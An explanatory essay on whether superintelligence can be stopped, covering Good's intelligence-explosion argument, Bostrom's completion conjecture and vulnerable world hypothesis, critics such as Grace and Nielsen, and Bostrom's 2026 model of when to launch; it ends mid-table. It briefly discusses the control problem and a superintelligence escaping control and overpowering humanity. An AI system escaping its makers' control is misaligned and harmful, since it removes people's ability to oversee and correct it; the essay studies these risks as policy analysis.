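# Whether the Development of Superintelligence Can Be Halted: Nick Bostrom's View and the Evidence

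## What an intelligence explosion is and what halting it could mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in the 1960s, and for decades the idea was discussed mostly in philosophy, science fiction and internet forums. It became a policy issue when AI companies began to use their models for parts of their own research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the subject's vocabulary, has long argued that people will probably build machines far more capable than themselves unless technological work stops. People who agree about the danger disagree about whether anyone could stop that work, which is a separate question from whether anyone should.

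The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds in *The Problem* (2024) that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if it arrives this decade. In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion and urged governments to act, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*. The economics writer Noah Smith accepts that an explosion would matter enormously, but he argues in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that only a complete halt could prevent one and that nobody could achieve such a halt. Researchers in the field remain divided on whether an explosion is possible at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

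### Good's argument

Good set out his reasoning in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He left implicit that the better machine must in turn design a still better one, and so on. In a shorter version of the argument three years earlier, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times as much, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a little to the cost. People could then educate the machine,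 teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

Good wanted this to happen. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. But he thought people could stop inventing after this machine only if it were "docile enough" to explain how to control it. Later quotations often omit this condition, though Vinge (1993) includes it in *Technological Singularity*. The condition is an early statement of the control problem, the problem of ensuring that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

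The premises do not justify the word "unquestionably". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers found that the argument depends on what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis may be false. If a 10 per cent gain in one generation led to a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns of this sort as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, though he leaned towards thinking the thesis plausible. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in ability separates Alan Turing from an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. He also showed that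 the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It also works for programming ability, provided that better programs write better programs and that the skill brings other useful skills with it.

### Bostrom's definition and his formula

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is too narrow to qualify, and so is a system that proves theorems no mathematician could prove but cannot plan, persuade or run a laboratory.

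To describe how fast a system might get there, Bostrom offers a simple relation, which *Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to that chapter of his book, gives as follows:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, whether it comes from people or from the system itself. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving the system further. Bostrom does not define intelligence in a measurable way, so the formula alone can't be used to make predictions. It is useful for separating effort from difficulty, which can move in opposite directions.

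Suppose a system starts at 100 on an invented intelligence scale, and each unit of effort raises its intelligence by one point. If engineers supply 50 units a year, it reaches 150, then 200, then 250, which is steady growth rather than an explosion. If the system does the work instead, and its effort each year equals half its intelligence at the start of that year, it also gains 50 points in the first year. Its growth after that depends on recalcitrance, meaning how much effort each further point takes.

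| End of year | Recalcitrance constant | Recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence | Recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 225 | 200 | 263 |
| 3 | 338 | 250 | 607 |

In the second year, the system supplies 75 units of effort in every column. If recalcitrance has stayed at 1, this effort produces a gain of 75 points. If it has risen to 1.5, the gain is 50 points, the same as the human engineers achieved, so there is no acceleration. If it has fallen to two thirds, the gain is 112.5 points.

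Economists write the same contest as an equation, dA/dt = kAʳ, in which A is capability, k is a constant and r measures how strongly capability increases its own growth. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains that growth is linear when r is 0 and exponential when r is 1, as in the column with constant recalcitrance. When r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Falling recalcitrance in the table corresponds to r equal to 2. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects real infinities. He also points out that the equation leaves out the time it takes to design, train and test each new system, which he calls the generation time. He proves that capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, which he thinks highly unlikely. Growth could still be faster than any exponential even if the generation time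 doesn't shrink that way.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve "intelligence explosion" for the infinite case. Most writers use the phrase for any very rapid, self-reinforcing rise, and Good's argument does not require the infinite case. The paper's more practical threshold is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up progress even though the supply of human researchers and training hardware stays fixed. In the basic model, this requires that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, counting every route by which better algorithms help. The figure is well below 1 per cent in most industries that economists have studied. As of September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged the feedback loop in AI to be below the threshold but strengthening.

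### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Engineers start with a network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are random at first. They train it on data, chiefly text and computer code. Specialised chips run the network to predict each next fragment of data, compare the prediction with the real fragment, and adjust the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After trillions of fragments, further training on tasks and graded answers turns the network into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long jobs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in this process, counted in FLOP. Training produces a file of weights, and running the model afterwards also takes chips.

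Algorithms are the methods that govern the whole procedure. Algorithmic progress means improving them so that the same capability takes less compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers find such improvements by running experiments, which also use chips, and existing models increasingly help them do so.

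Three of the four main ingredients, algorithms, data and weights, are information that can be copied. Engineers can publish an algorithm in a paper or remember it when they change jobs. Data can be copied from disk to disk, and so can weights. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A company can guard its weights, but it cannot recall a leaked copy, and anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The fourth ingredient, chips, is physical. Chips are made in factories, need electricity and cooling, and can each be in only one place at a time, so an inspector can in principle count them, although a count does not reveal what they are computing. A government that wanted to stop development could confiscate chips, but it could only forbid people to use what they already know. Algorithmic progress also lowers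 the number of chips that a forbidden project would need.

### Four things "halt" can mean

A slowdown lowers the pace of development without stopping it. One example, from Ord's list of restrictions, is a limit on how much capability may rise in a month. Smith objects that if an explosion begins at a fixed level of capability, halving the pace only delays it, for example from 2032 to 2037 or from 2028 to 2030. That is correct, but the value of the delay depends on what people do with the extra years, and Smith doubts that alignment research (work on giving AI suitable goals) could keep up with an explosion however long its head start.

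A pause stops development until a set date or until a condition is met. Someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, so a pause until "the systems are safe" can last a month or a century depending on who decides. A pause can also leave an overhang, in which hardware or methods accumulate unused and capability jumps when work resumes.

A ban has no planned end. It may cover a single technique, such as certain ways of having AI improve AI, or superintelligence altogether. Politicians sometimes want a pause on one thing and a ban on another. Arizona congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, for example, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A ban on superintelligence probably becomes harder to maintain over time, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better.

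Interrupting an explosion already under way is different, because by then AI systems are doing much of the work and there is less and less time to decide. *Superintelligence 6* gives Bostrom's ranges for the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence: decades or centuries in a slow takeoff, months or years in a moderate one, and minutes to days in a fast one. A government could legislate during a slow takeoff and perhaps act by emergency order during a moderate one, but no institution would have time to deliberate during a fast one.

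A toy model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, shows how little time there might be to intervene. In the model, computing speed doubles every two years until AI takes over the research behind the doublings. The next doubling still takes two years, but the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the one after takes one year, the third takes six months, and the infinite series ends after four years. An authority that waited for three doublings before it believed the trend would have used up three and a half of those four years. Real loops have slower parts. Ord expects the time needed to train a new generation to reach a floor, and new chips need factories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a paper on civilizational risk (2026), adds that the loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together and need not be one program rewriting its own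 code. If so, it could be interrupted at any of these parts that it cannot run without.

### Three things "inevitable" can mean

The strongest claim of inevitability, that superintelligence will arrive whatever anyone does, is hard to defend. Chalmers stated his own conclusion only "absent defeaters", by which he meant anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to build intelligent systems. Nuclear war, a loss of interest and active prevention would all be defeaters, and all are possible.

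On a weaker reading, superintelligence will arrive unless work on it stops everywhere. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture has this form. It holds that if technological effort does not effectively cease, every important basic capability that is possible will be obtained. A halt in one country does not count against the conjecture, since work continues elsewhere. A worldwide halt would also be consistent with it, and the conjecture leaves open whether one will happen.

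On the remaining, political reading, superintelligence will come because nobody has both the power and the wish to stop it. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings a military or commercial advantage, and whoever forbids it lets someone else have it first. Chalmers heard the same reasoning at the West Point military academy, where cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not try to prevent human-level AI, since a foreign power might then build it first. Yet Chalmers thought the most likely reasons an explosion might not occur were that people would not want to create one or would actively prevent it, though he doubted that prevention could last indefinitely.

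Whether this political claim is true can change from year to year, because it depends on who controls the ingredients and what they want. A campaigner may want a halt but have no power to bring one about, and a leading company can stop its own work without being able to stop its rivals. Common Dreams reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink its assumption that superintelligence is inevitable and said that a good outcome probably requires the whole industry to leave its default path. Wang could at most change Meta's course, and everyone else would still face the competitive pressure that Vinge described.

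## Why Bostrom expects superintelligence to be built

Bostrom set out his reasons in four works: the paper *Existential Risks* (2002), the essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the book *Superintelligence* (2014), above all its fourteenth chapter, and the paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Put together, they give an argument with five premises:

1. Superintelligence is physically possible.
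2. Many companies, governments and researchers want it, or want things that lead to it.
3. The knowledge needed to build it spreads, and nobody can recall it afterwards.
4. Several routes lead to it, so closing one of them is not enough.
5. No authority can stop everyone who might try.

The conclusion is that someone will eventually build superintelligence if technological work continues.

Bostrom argued for the first premise in a 2017 interview with Byron Reese for the podcast *Voices in AI*. He reasoned that the human brain is a finite biological system of about three pounds, so matter can reach human-level intelligence, and he sees no reason to think that the brain comes anywhere near the maximum. The brain is good evidence that human-level machines are possible, but weaker evidence for superintelligence, which also requires a lot of room above the human level. He also described two of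 the routes. Engineers could work out the brain's architecture and learning methods and run them on a computer, or they could ignore the brain and find their own algorithms, which he thought might be faster.

The premises about demand and the spread of knowledge go back to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes at length in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). In that paper, Bostrom wrote that it is "probably impossible" to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He also thought it extremely hard to stop a technology from spreading further once many people share it. But he limited his claim that a watertight ban would be difficult to a world with many independent powers and fairly little surveillance, and to technologies that need neither rare materials nor large manufacturing plants.

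Frontier AI does not clearly meet the last condition, since the chips used for training come from very large factories. Nielsen's example is ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits on chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that ASML's technology is surprisingly hard to copy, and he thinks catching up might take well over a decade. But he observes that small teams with limited resources can often outperform a frontier system a few years after its release. Bostrom's 2002 reasoning therefore fits AI's algorithms and weights much better than its hardware.

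### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom bases this conclusion on the technological completion conjecture, which claims that people will obtain every important basic capability that is possible unless technological effort effectively ceases. He calls the conjecture a bolder form of an idea he gives first, that people will obtain most such capabilities in the long run. He allows that someone might find the idea plausible without believing the conjecture is strictly true.

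Bostrom argues that neglecting a technology does not prevent its invention. If nobody funds a line of research, progress elsewhere may open an indirect way to the same capability. Or instruments and understanding may improve so much that the neglected direct way takes only a tiny effort. In AI, for example, the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen steeply since 2019.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would achieve it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science and technology in general continued.

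The conjecture allows that a technology may never be developed if scientific and technological effort as a whole ceases. A worldwide ban on AI research alone would not meet that condition. Chip design, neuroscience and mathematics would continue, and if the conjecture is true, they would eventually make superintelligence easy enough for some small group to build despite the ban. If the ban instead held forever while the rest of science flourished, the conjecture would be false. The conjecture therefore can't be used to prove that a permanent ban must fail, because whether such a ban could last is part of what is in dispute.

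Research could still stop. Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that nobody can take continued effort for granted, especially when the subject is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of something comparably final. The four futures he considers in the 2009 essay are extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction would end research, and a permanent plateau might mean that research had ended too, but campaigners for a halt have neither outcome in mind.

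The conjecture also does not include a date. A ban that lasted two hundred years and then failed would be consistent with it. The lack of a date makes the conjecture hard to refute and of limited use to a government deciding what to do in the next twenty years. Bostrom makes a related point about prediction with the example of a traveller whose position one hour into a journey may be hard to guess, although everyone knows where she will be after five. When he discusses timing, he relies on other evidence. He told Reese that surveys of machine learning experts had given a median date of 2040 or 2050 for an even chance of AI that can do everything humans can do, but he stressed that this was opinion and could be wrong in either direction.

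Bostrom points out that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it, so even if the conjecture is right, people might learn how to build a superintelligence and decide not to. The argument therefore also needs the premises about demand and the lack of an authority, because superintelligence would remain unbuilt only if everyone able to build it refrained. Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty parties could each build it and that each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in a given decade. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty refrain is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With only three such parties, it is about 86 per cent. The number of capable parties therefore matters a great deal, and an agreement between them could change the result by making their decisions depend on each other.

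### The objection that cutting research is futile

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses what he calls the futility objection. When a policymaker proposes to cut funding for dangerous research, scientists often reply that the cut would achieve nothing. If the technology is feasible, somebody else will develop it, and the more powerful it promises to be, the surer this is. Bostrom remarks that people almost never raise this objection against funding increases, although it should apply to them too. If other countries will do the same work anyway, a government that pays for more of it is wasting taxpayers' money.

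He offers two explanations for the double standard. Researchers may be biased in favour of arguments that bring them money. Or the standard may make sense as national self-interest. Suppose a technology gives a small benefit to the country that develops it and does a larger harm to the world. A country that believes the harm will happen whatever it does still has reason to develop the technology for the benefit, even if it cares about everyone else.

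This reasoning depends on the belief that restraint makes no difference. If restraint lowers the probability of the harm by some amount p, it prevents an expected harm of pH, and a country that cares about everyone should refrain whenever pH is greater than B. If H is a hundred times B, a reduction of just over one percentage point is enough. A country that counts only the harm to itself, and would suffer a twentieth of H, benefits from restraint only if restraint lowers the probability by more than 20 percentage points. One country's decision could easily have an effect between those two figures, and then the country should refrain on moral grounds even though proceeding would serve its own interests.

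Bostrom rejects the objection even assuming the technological completion conjecture is true. Development efforts may cease, so the conjecture's condition may not be met. Even if people were certain to develop a technology eventually, it would still matter when, by whom and in what circumstances, and funding and other policies can affect all three. His expectation that superintelligence will come is therefore compatible with thinking that a delay is possible and worth having. Readers who take his view as a reason to do nothing about the pace of AI are relying on the objection he rejects.

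### What he recommends instead of a halt

Bostrom's alternative is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other dangers. A government following this principle would judge a policy by how it changes the order in which technologies arrive. A measure that delayed a new weapon by five years but delayed the defence against it by ten would be a bad one.

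In 2002 he thought the principle favoured getting superintelligence early. In the passage that Nielsen quotes, he argued that superintelligence would help against other dangers, such as self-replicating nanomachines, while nanotechnology would do little against the dangers of superintelligence. He repeated the argument in 2014 but added that it assumes building superintelligence is equally risky whenever people do it. He gave what he called quite strong reasons for thinking that the risk would fall over several decades, mainly that researchers had only recently recognised the control problem and needed time to work on it.

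The qualification can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk from nanotechnology is 10 per cent, that the risk from superintelligence is 20 per cent, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the nanotechnology risk. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If it comes second, people have to survive both, and the total is 28 per cent. But if the delay gives researchers time to cut the risk from superintelligence to 5 per cent, the total falls to 14.5 per cent, and waiting is better. The disagreement is over how much safer a delay would make superintelligence and how dangerous the world would be in the meantime.

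Bostrom was fairly relaxed about the second of these questions in 2014. He distinguished a state risk, which builds up as long as the world stays in a certain condition, from a step risk, which comes from a single transition. The chance of an asteroid impact is a state risk, and the creation of superintelligence might be a step risk. He judged that waiting a decade while state risk was low would add very little danger and might considerably improve preparation for the step. This reasoning supports a long pause, although he did not call for one. He was also counting the interests of future people. Counting only people alive now gives more reason to hurry, since most of them will otherwise die of ordinary causes. He took this perspective in a 2026 mathematical paper on timing.

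Bostrom therefore wanted researchers to solve as much of the control problem as they could in advance. People usually learn safety by trial and error. As he told Reese, cars crash and then someone invents seat belts, but nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe. Solving the control problem thus requires foresight and theory, and he thought greater intellectual ability might help more than additional years of experience. So he tentatively favoured enhancing human cognition, even though smarter people would also build AI sooner.

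His other main recommendation was collaboration. He and two colleagues showed in a formal model that teams have a reason to neglect safety when they fear losing a race, and a joint project would remove some of that pressure. He also proposed a common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in keeping with widely shared ethical ideals. Commitments are easier to obtain early, because nobody yet knows who will be ahead and everyone has some reason to want the winner to share.

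Differential technological development can be hard to apply. Nielsen lists technologies that are hard to classify as protective or dangerous. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely. Bostrom's 2019 paper treats some kinds of geoengineering as dangerous because a single person could use them to alter the climate, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Superintelligence is also hard to classify. Bostrom thought in 2002 that its development should be sped up, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now agree. A government could adopt the principle and still not know whether to fund a particular AI project.

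Work on one technology may also lead to another. Bostrom warned that partial success at brain emulation, the copying of a working brain into software, could teach engineers enough about the brain to build a cruder, brain-inspired AI first. He thought that outcome might be worse than ordinary AI, so funding emulation could be a mistake even if emulation were the safest route to machine intelligence.

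### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In the 2019 paper Bostrom turns from what technology makes possible to what governments can prevent. He compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball is an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. People have drawn many balls but so far no black one, which he puts down mainly to luck. They cannot put a ball back, because nobody can uninvent a technology.

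Bostrom's best-known example concerns nuclear weapons, which are difficult to make because they need scarce material. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion using materials anyone could buy. Some of the people able to do it would have wanted to, and no police force could have watched them all. Nobody could have been sure beforehand that physics ruled this out.

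Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable means of solving global coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause destruction even if doing so badly harmed them.

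He considers four ways to make such a world stable:

- restrict technological development
- change people's motives, so that fewer would choose to cause destruction
- establish extremely effective preventive policing
- establish effective global governance

Bostrom considers it unrealistic to stop technology altogether, because that would require something close to an end of inventive activity everywhere. He adds that success would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would permanently lose most of what it might have achieved. He thinks that limiting particular dangerous lines of work can be worthwhile, and he restates differential technological development as the way to choose which ones to limit. But he doubts that such limits can be a complete solution, since somebody would have to recognise every dangerous invention in time and stop everyone from pursuing it.

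Bostrom thinks changing people's motives would help only a little, because even a very small number of destructive people could be enough to cause a catastrophe. That leaves policing and global governance as the general remedies. He acknowledges that both could make a permanent tyranny possible, and the policing he describes would involve surveillance of almost everything people do. Surveillance that extensive might be needed to stop anyone with a powerful home computer from building superintelligence, but much less would be needed to stop a few companies that rely on giant data centres.

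The fifth premise, that no authority can stop everyone, is a fact about present institutions, and in this paper Bostrom describes what different institutions would look like. Creating them might be unlikely or undesirable, but he does not present it as impossible. The 2002 paper already hinted that the premise could change, since it limited the claim about bans to "today's world".

### Whether he calls superintelligence inevitable

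Bostrom's statements show that he expects superintelligence to be built but has some doubt, although other people have used the word "inevitable" for his view. When Reese asked how he could conclude that human-level AI was "all but inevitable", Bostrom replied that "ultimately it seems to be possible". He then said he thought that if people continued as they had, they would eventually find algorithms with the learning and planning ability that makes humans smart. Earlier in the conversation, he had said that he expected human-level AI eventually, and probably superintelligence shortly after that. Asked later how likely a catastrophe was, he said only that there was "enough of a chance" that people would develop superintelligence, perhaps within the lifetime of some people then alive, and that it could go wrong. He thought this justified research as an insurance policy.

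Quoting Bostrom out of context can make him sound more certain than he is. A caption in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 profile of him in The New Yorker, quotes him as saying that the very long-term future of humanity "may be relatively easy to predict". In *The Future of Humanity*, he goes on in the same sentence to explain that natural sciences such as cosmology can study that future. He is referring to the fate of the universe over immense periods, so the remark does not support a forecast about AI.

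Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, quotes Bostrom as telling the *London Standard* that the world appeared to be "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as intelligent as people. He did not claim that nobody could change this course.

In 2026 he spoke more often about the harm of never building superintelligence. According to Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), a Brazilian report on his interview with *Wired*, he answered those who fear that AI will kill everyone by saying that everyone dies if nobody builds it. He meant that ageing and disease will kill the people now alive unless medicine advances radically. That is a reason to want superintelligence, and his arguing for it suggests he does not think it is already settled whether superintelligence will be built.

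In an interview with the Swiss news site Watson, *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, Bostrom discussed policy but did not mention a halt. He wanted rules that keep changing as AI develops, stronger physical and institutional barriers if dangerous knowledge becomes available to everyone, and, in the long term, a cooperative worldwide effort to develop AI. He also advised Europe to speed up its investment considerably and build large data centres, or it might have no place in the negotiations. He assumed that the United States and China would continue developing AI. If many governments follow his advice, more parties will be able to build the most advanced systems, and more will have to sign any later agreement to stop.

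Bostrom's strongest statements are in his own writing. In 2002 he described the dangers of superintelligence as ones that people would have to face at some point "no matter what", which amounts to calling superintelligence inevitable, although he did not use the word. Near the end of *Superintelligence* he compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A child who found a bomb should put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a separate trigger, and he rates the chances that they will all have the sense to put it down as "almost nil". By then his claim was a very pessimistic estimate of how people would behave. The completion conjecture, the general claim in his theory, is conditional, and he had already acknowledged that it might be false.

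Bostrom is very confident that superintelligence will be built, but in the later texts and these interviews he does not say that it must be. He thinks people are unlikely to stop developing it and would lose a great deal if they stopped for ever. In 2014 he also thought they would probably benefit from more time. Readers who remember only that he thinks people are unlikely to stop will mistake his view for a claim that resistance is pointless.

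### Whether inevitability is a choice presented as a fact

Some critics think that calling superintelligence inevitable makes it more likely to be built. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of spreading a story that godlike AI is bound to arrive and only they can keep humanity safe from it. The story is convenient for companies that want to build AI with little interference, but that doesn't make it false, and Bostrom's argument has to be judged on its premises.

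In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the researcher Katja Grace argued that people worried about AI had dismissed slowing it down too quickly, often because they assumed nobody could do it. Societies have held back from or greatly slowed technologies with obvious value, including human cloning, nuclear power and geoengineering, usually without a world government. She also questioned the comparison with an ordinary arms race, in which each side does better by building the weapon whatever the other side does. If AI is likely to kill its builder too, winning may be no better than losing, and a well-informed government would have a selfish reason to stop. Governments' actions would then depend on their beliefs about the danger, which argument can change.

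Her essay mainly challenges the premise that many parties want superintelligence, which Bostrom's argument more or less assumes. Nielsen similarly argues that a technology's commercial potential is not fixed, because public opinion and regulation can raise its costs. He thinks it plausible that opposition to nuclear power stopped or considerably delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology without any direct ban, by making them too expensive to explore. He anticipates the reply that those technologies then had no large commercial potential and so do not count against Bostrom's claim. But if opposition can remove commercial potential, the claim that nobody can stop commercially promising technologies becomes close to empty.

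Nielsen also finds the 2002 paper too dismissive of imperfect bans. He writes that the locks on his house are worth having even though they would not stop a determined burglar. Bostrom had already answered this objection in the paper by accepting that imperfect regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because a little cheating does only a little harm. With self-replicating machines, however, a single breach could be fatal. Superintelligence resembles the machines if the first system to escape control could overpower everyone, and the chemicals if early failures would be limited and people could recover from them.

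Even in the dangerous case, restrictions on development have some value because they take time to overcome. Bostrom and his critics disagree less on this point than they seem to. The best reply to Grace's examples on Bostrom's behalf is that most of them show delay or restraint so far, and the completion conjecture allows for both. Nuclear power plants operate in many countries, and somebody may yet clone a human being. But this reply defends only the claim that a halt would not be permanent. Grace's proposal to slow AI down does not need a permanent halt, and Bostrom himself gives reasons to want the extra years in his discussion of state risks and step risks.

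They disagree more seriously about whether enough of the capable parties could agree, and the historical examples are weaker evidence on this question than they look. Few governments believed that human cloning would bring them wealth or military power, while many believe this of AI, so the incentive to defect from an agreement on AI would be far greater. But hardly anyone thought that cloning could cause human extinction, so a government that came to believe the warnings about AI would have a much stronger reason to comply.

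In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a series of short online posts, Kulveit objects to what he calls "complete technological determinism" because it excludes the possibility that humanity could learn to act more deliberately. He concedes that humanity is not very coordinated now, but he thinks the trend is towards more coordination, and that a civilisation able to form intentions could choose which technologies to develop. This objection applies less to Bostrom's later work than to his 2002 paper, since in 2019 he describes how the world might leave its semi-anarchic condition. However, Bostrom told Reese that humanity does not have a very good record of anticipating problems and acting before they arrive. The nearest precedent he could name was the early effort to think ahead about nuclear weapons and their spread.

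## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In 2014 Bostrom thought that waiting a decade would add little danger and might make superintelligence considerably safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculated how long people should wait before launching a superintelligence if all that counts is how long and how well the people already alive will live. In most of his cases, the best wait is a few years or less. In many, launching immediately is best, even where a launch might well kill everyone.

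Philosophers call a view person-affecting if it counts only the interests of existing people. An impersonal view also counts the people who will live later if humanity survives, which makes extinction far worse because it prevents all those lives. Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work. He also left out what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that the world is a simulation or that digital minds have moral status, although he thinks these considerations matter. He doesn't define AGI and superintelligence precisely because his argument doesn't depend on the boundary between them.

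Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. Other writers compare it to Russian roulette, which a player can survive by declining to play. Bostrom's patient will probably die within months without the operation, though the risk on any one day is small. The operation might kill the patient at once, but success would bring many healthy years. The patient could wait for a better surgeon, but might die first. The comparison is fair in that people will still die if nobody launches a superintelligence, about 170,000 of them every day. It is less fair because a failed operation kills one patient who agreed to it, while a failed launch would also kill the people who objected, and nobody would be born after them.

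### The go/no-go calculation

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes the average living person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He supposes that if a launch succeeds, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

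Let x be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97 per cent. The limit is this high because life after success would be very long. If success raised remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good.

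Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong, and in the discussion there he denied that its result makes a 97 per cent risk acceptable. He said the result shows only that, under the paper's assumptions, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. He also said he had picked the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. But his table of these risk limits is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers had some reason to misunderstand him.

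### How long to wait

He then lets the launch date vary. Researchers make AI safer in the meantime, but people go on dying. The model uses these quantities:

- t is the number of years until launch, and t* is the best value of t
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone
- g is the fraction by which safety work reduces that probability each year
- r = −ln(1 − g) is the same rate in continuous form, so the risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt)
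- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40 or 2.5 per cent
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 per cent

The expected number of remaining years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time an average person lives before the launch. The rest is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the best date:

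t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly safety progress (g) | r | Quantity in brackets | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.72 | none | 50% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 2.68 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 14.8 | 3.9 years | 3.4% |

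The middle rate gives the longest wait because a delay is worth continuing only while it removes risk faster than people die. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and progress is 1 per cent a year, a year's delay lowers the risk by half a percentage point. But 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay loses more lives than it saves. At 10 per cent progress, the first year lowers the risk by five points, and waiting remains worthwhile for nine years. At 50 per cent progress, researchers remove most of the risk within four years, so waiting longer would save few lives. For the same starting risk, the wait peaks at about 9.6 years when progress is between 7 and 8 per cent a year, and it is zero when progress is below about 2.3 per cent.

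Bostrom then adds three refinements. He discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, which makes the centuries after a launch count for less. He supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good. Finally, he allows for the fact that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. The best waits, again for a starting risk of 50 per cent, change as follows:

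| Assumptions | 1% progress | 10% progress | 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
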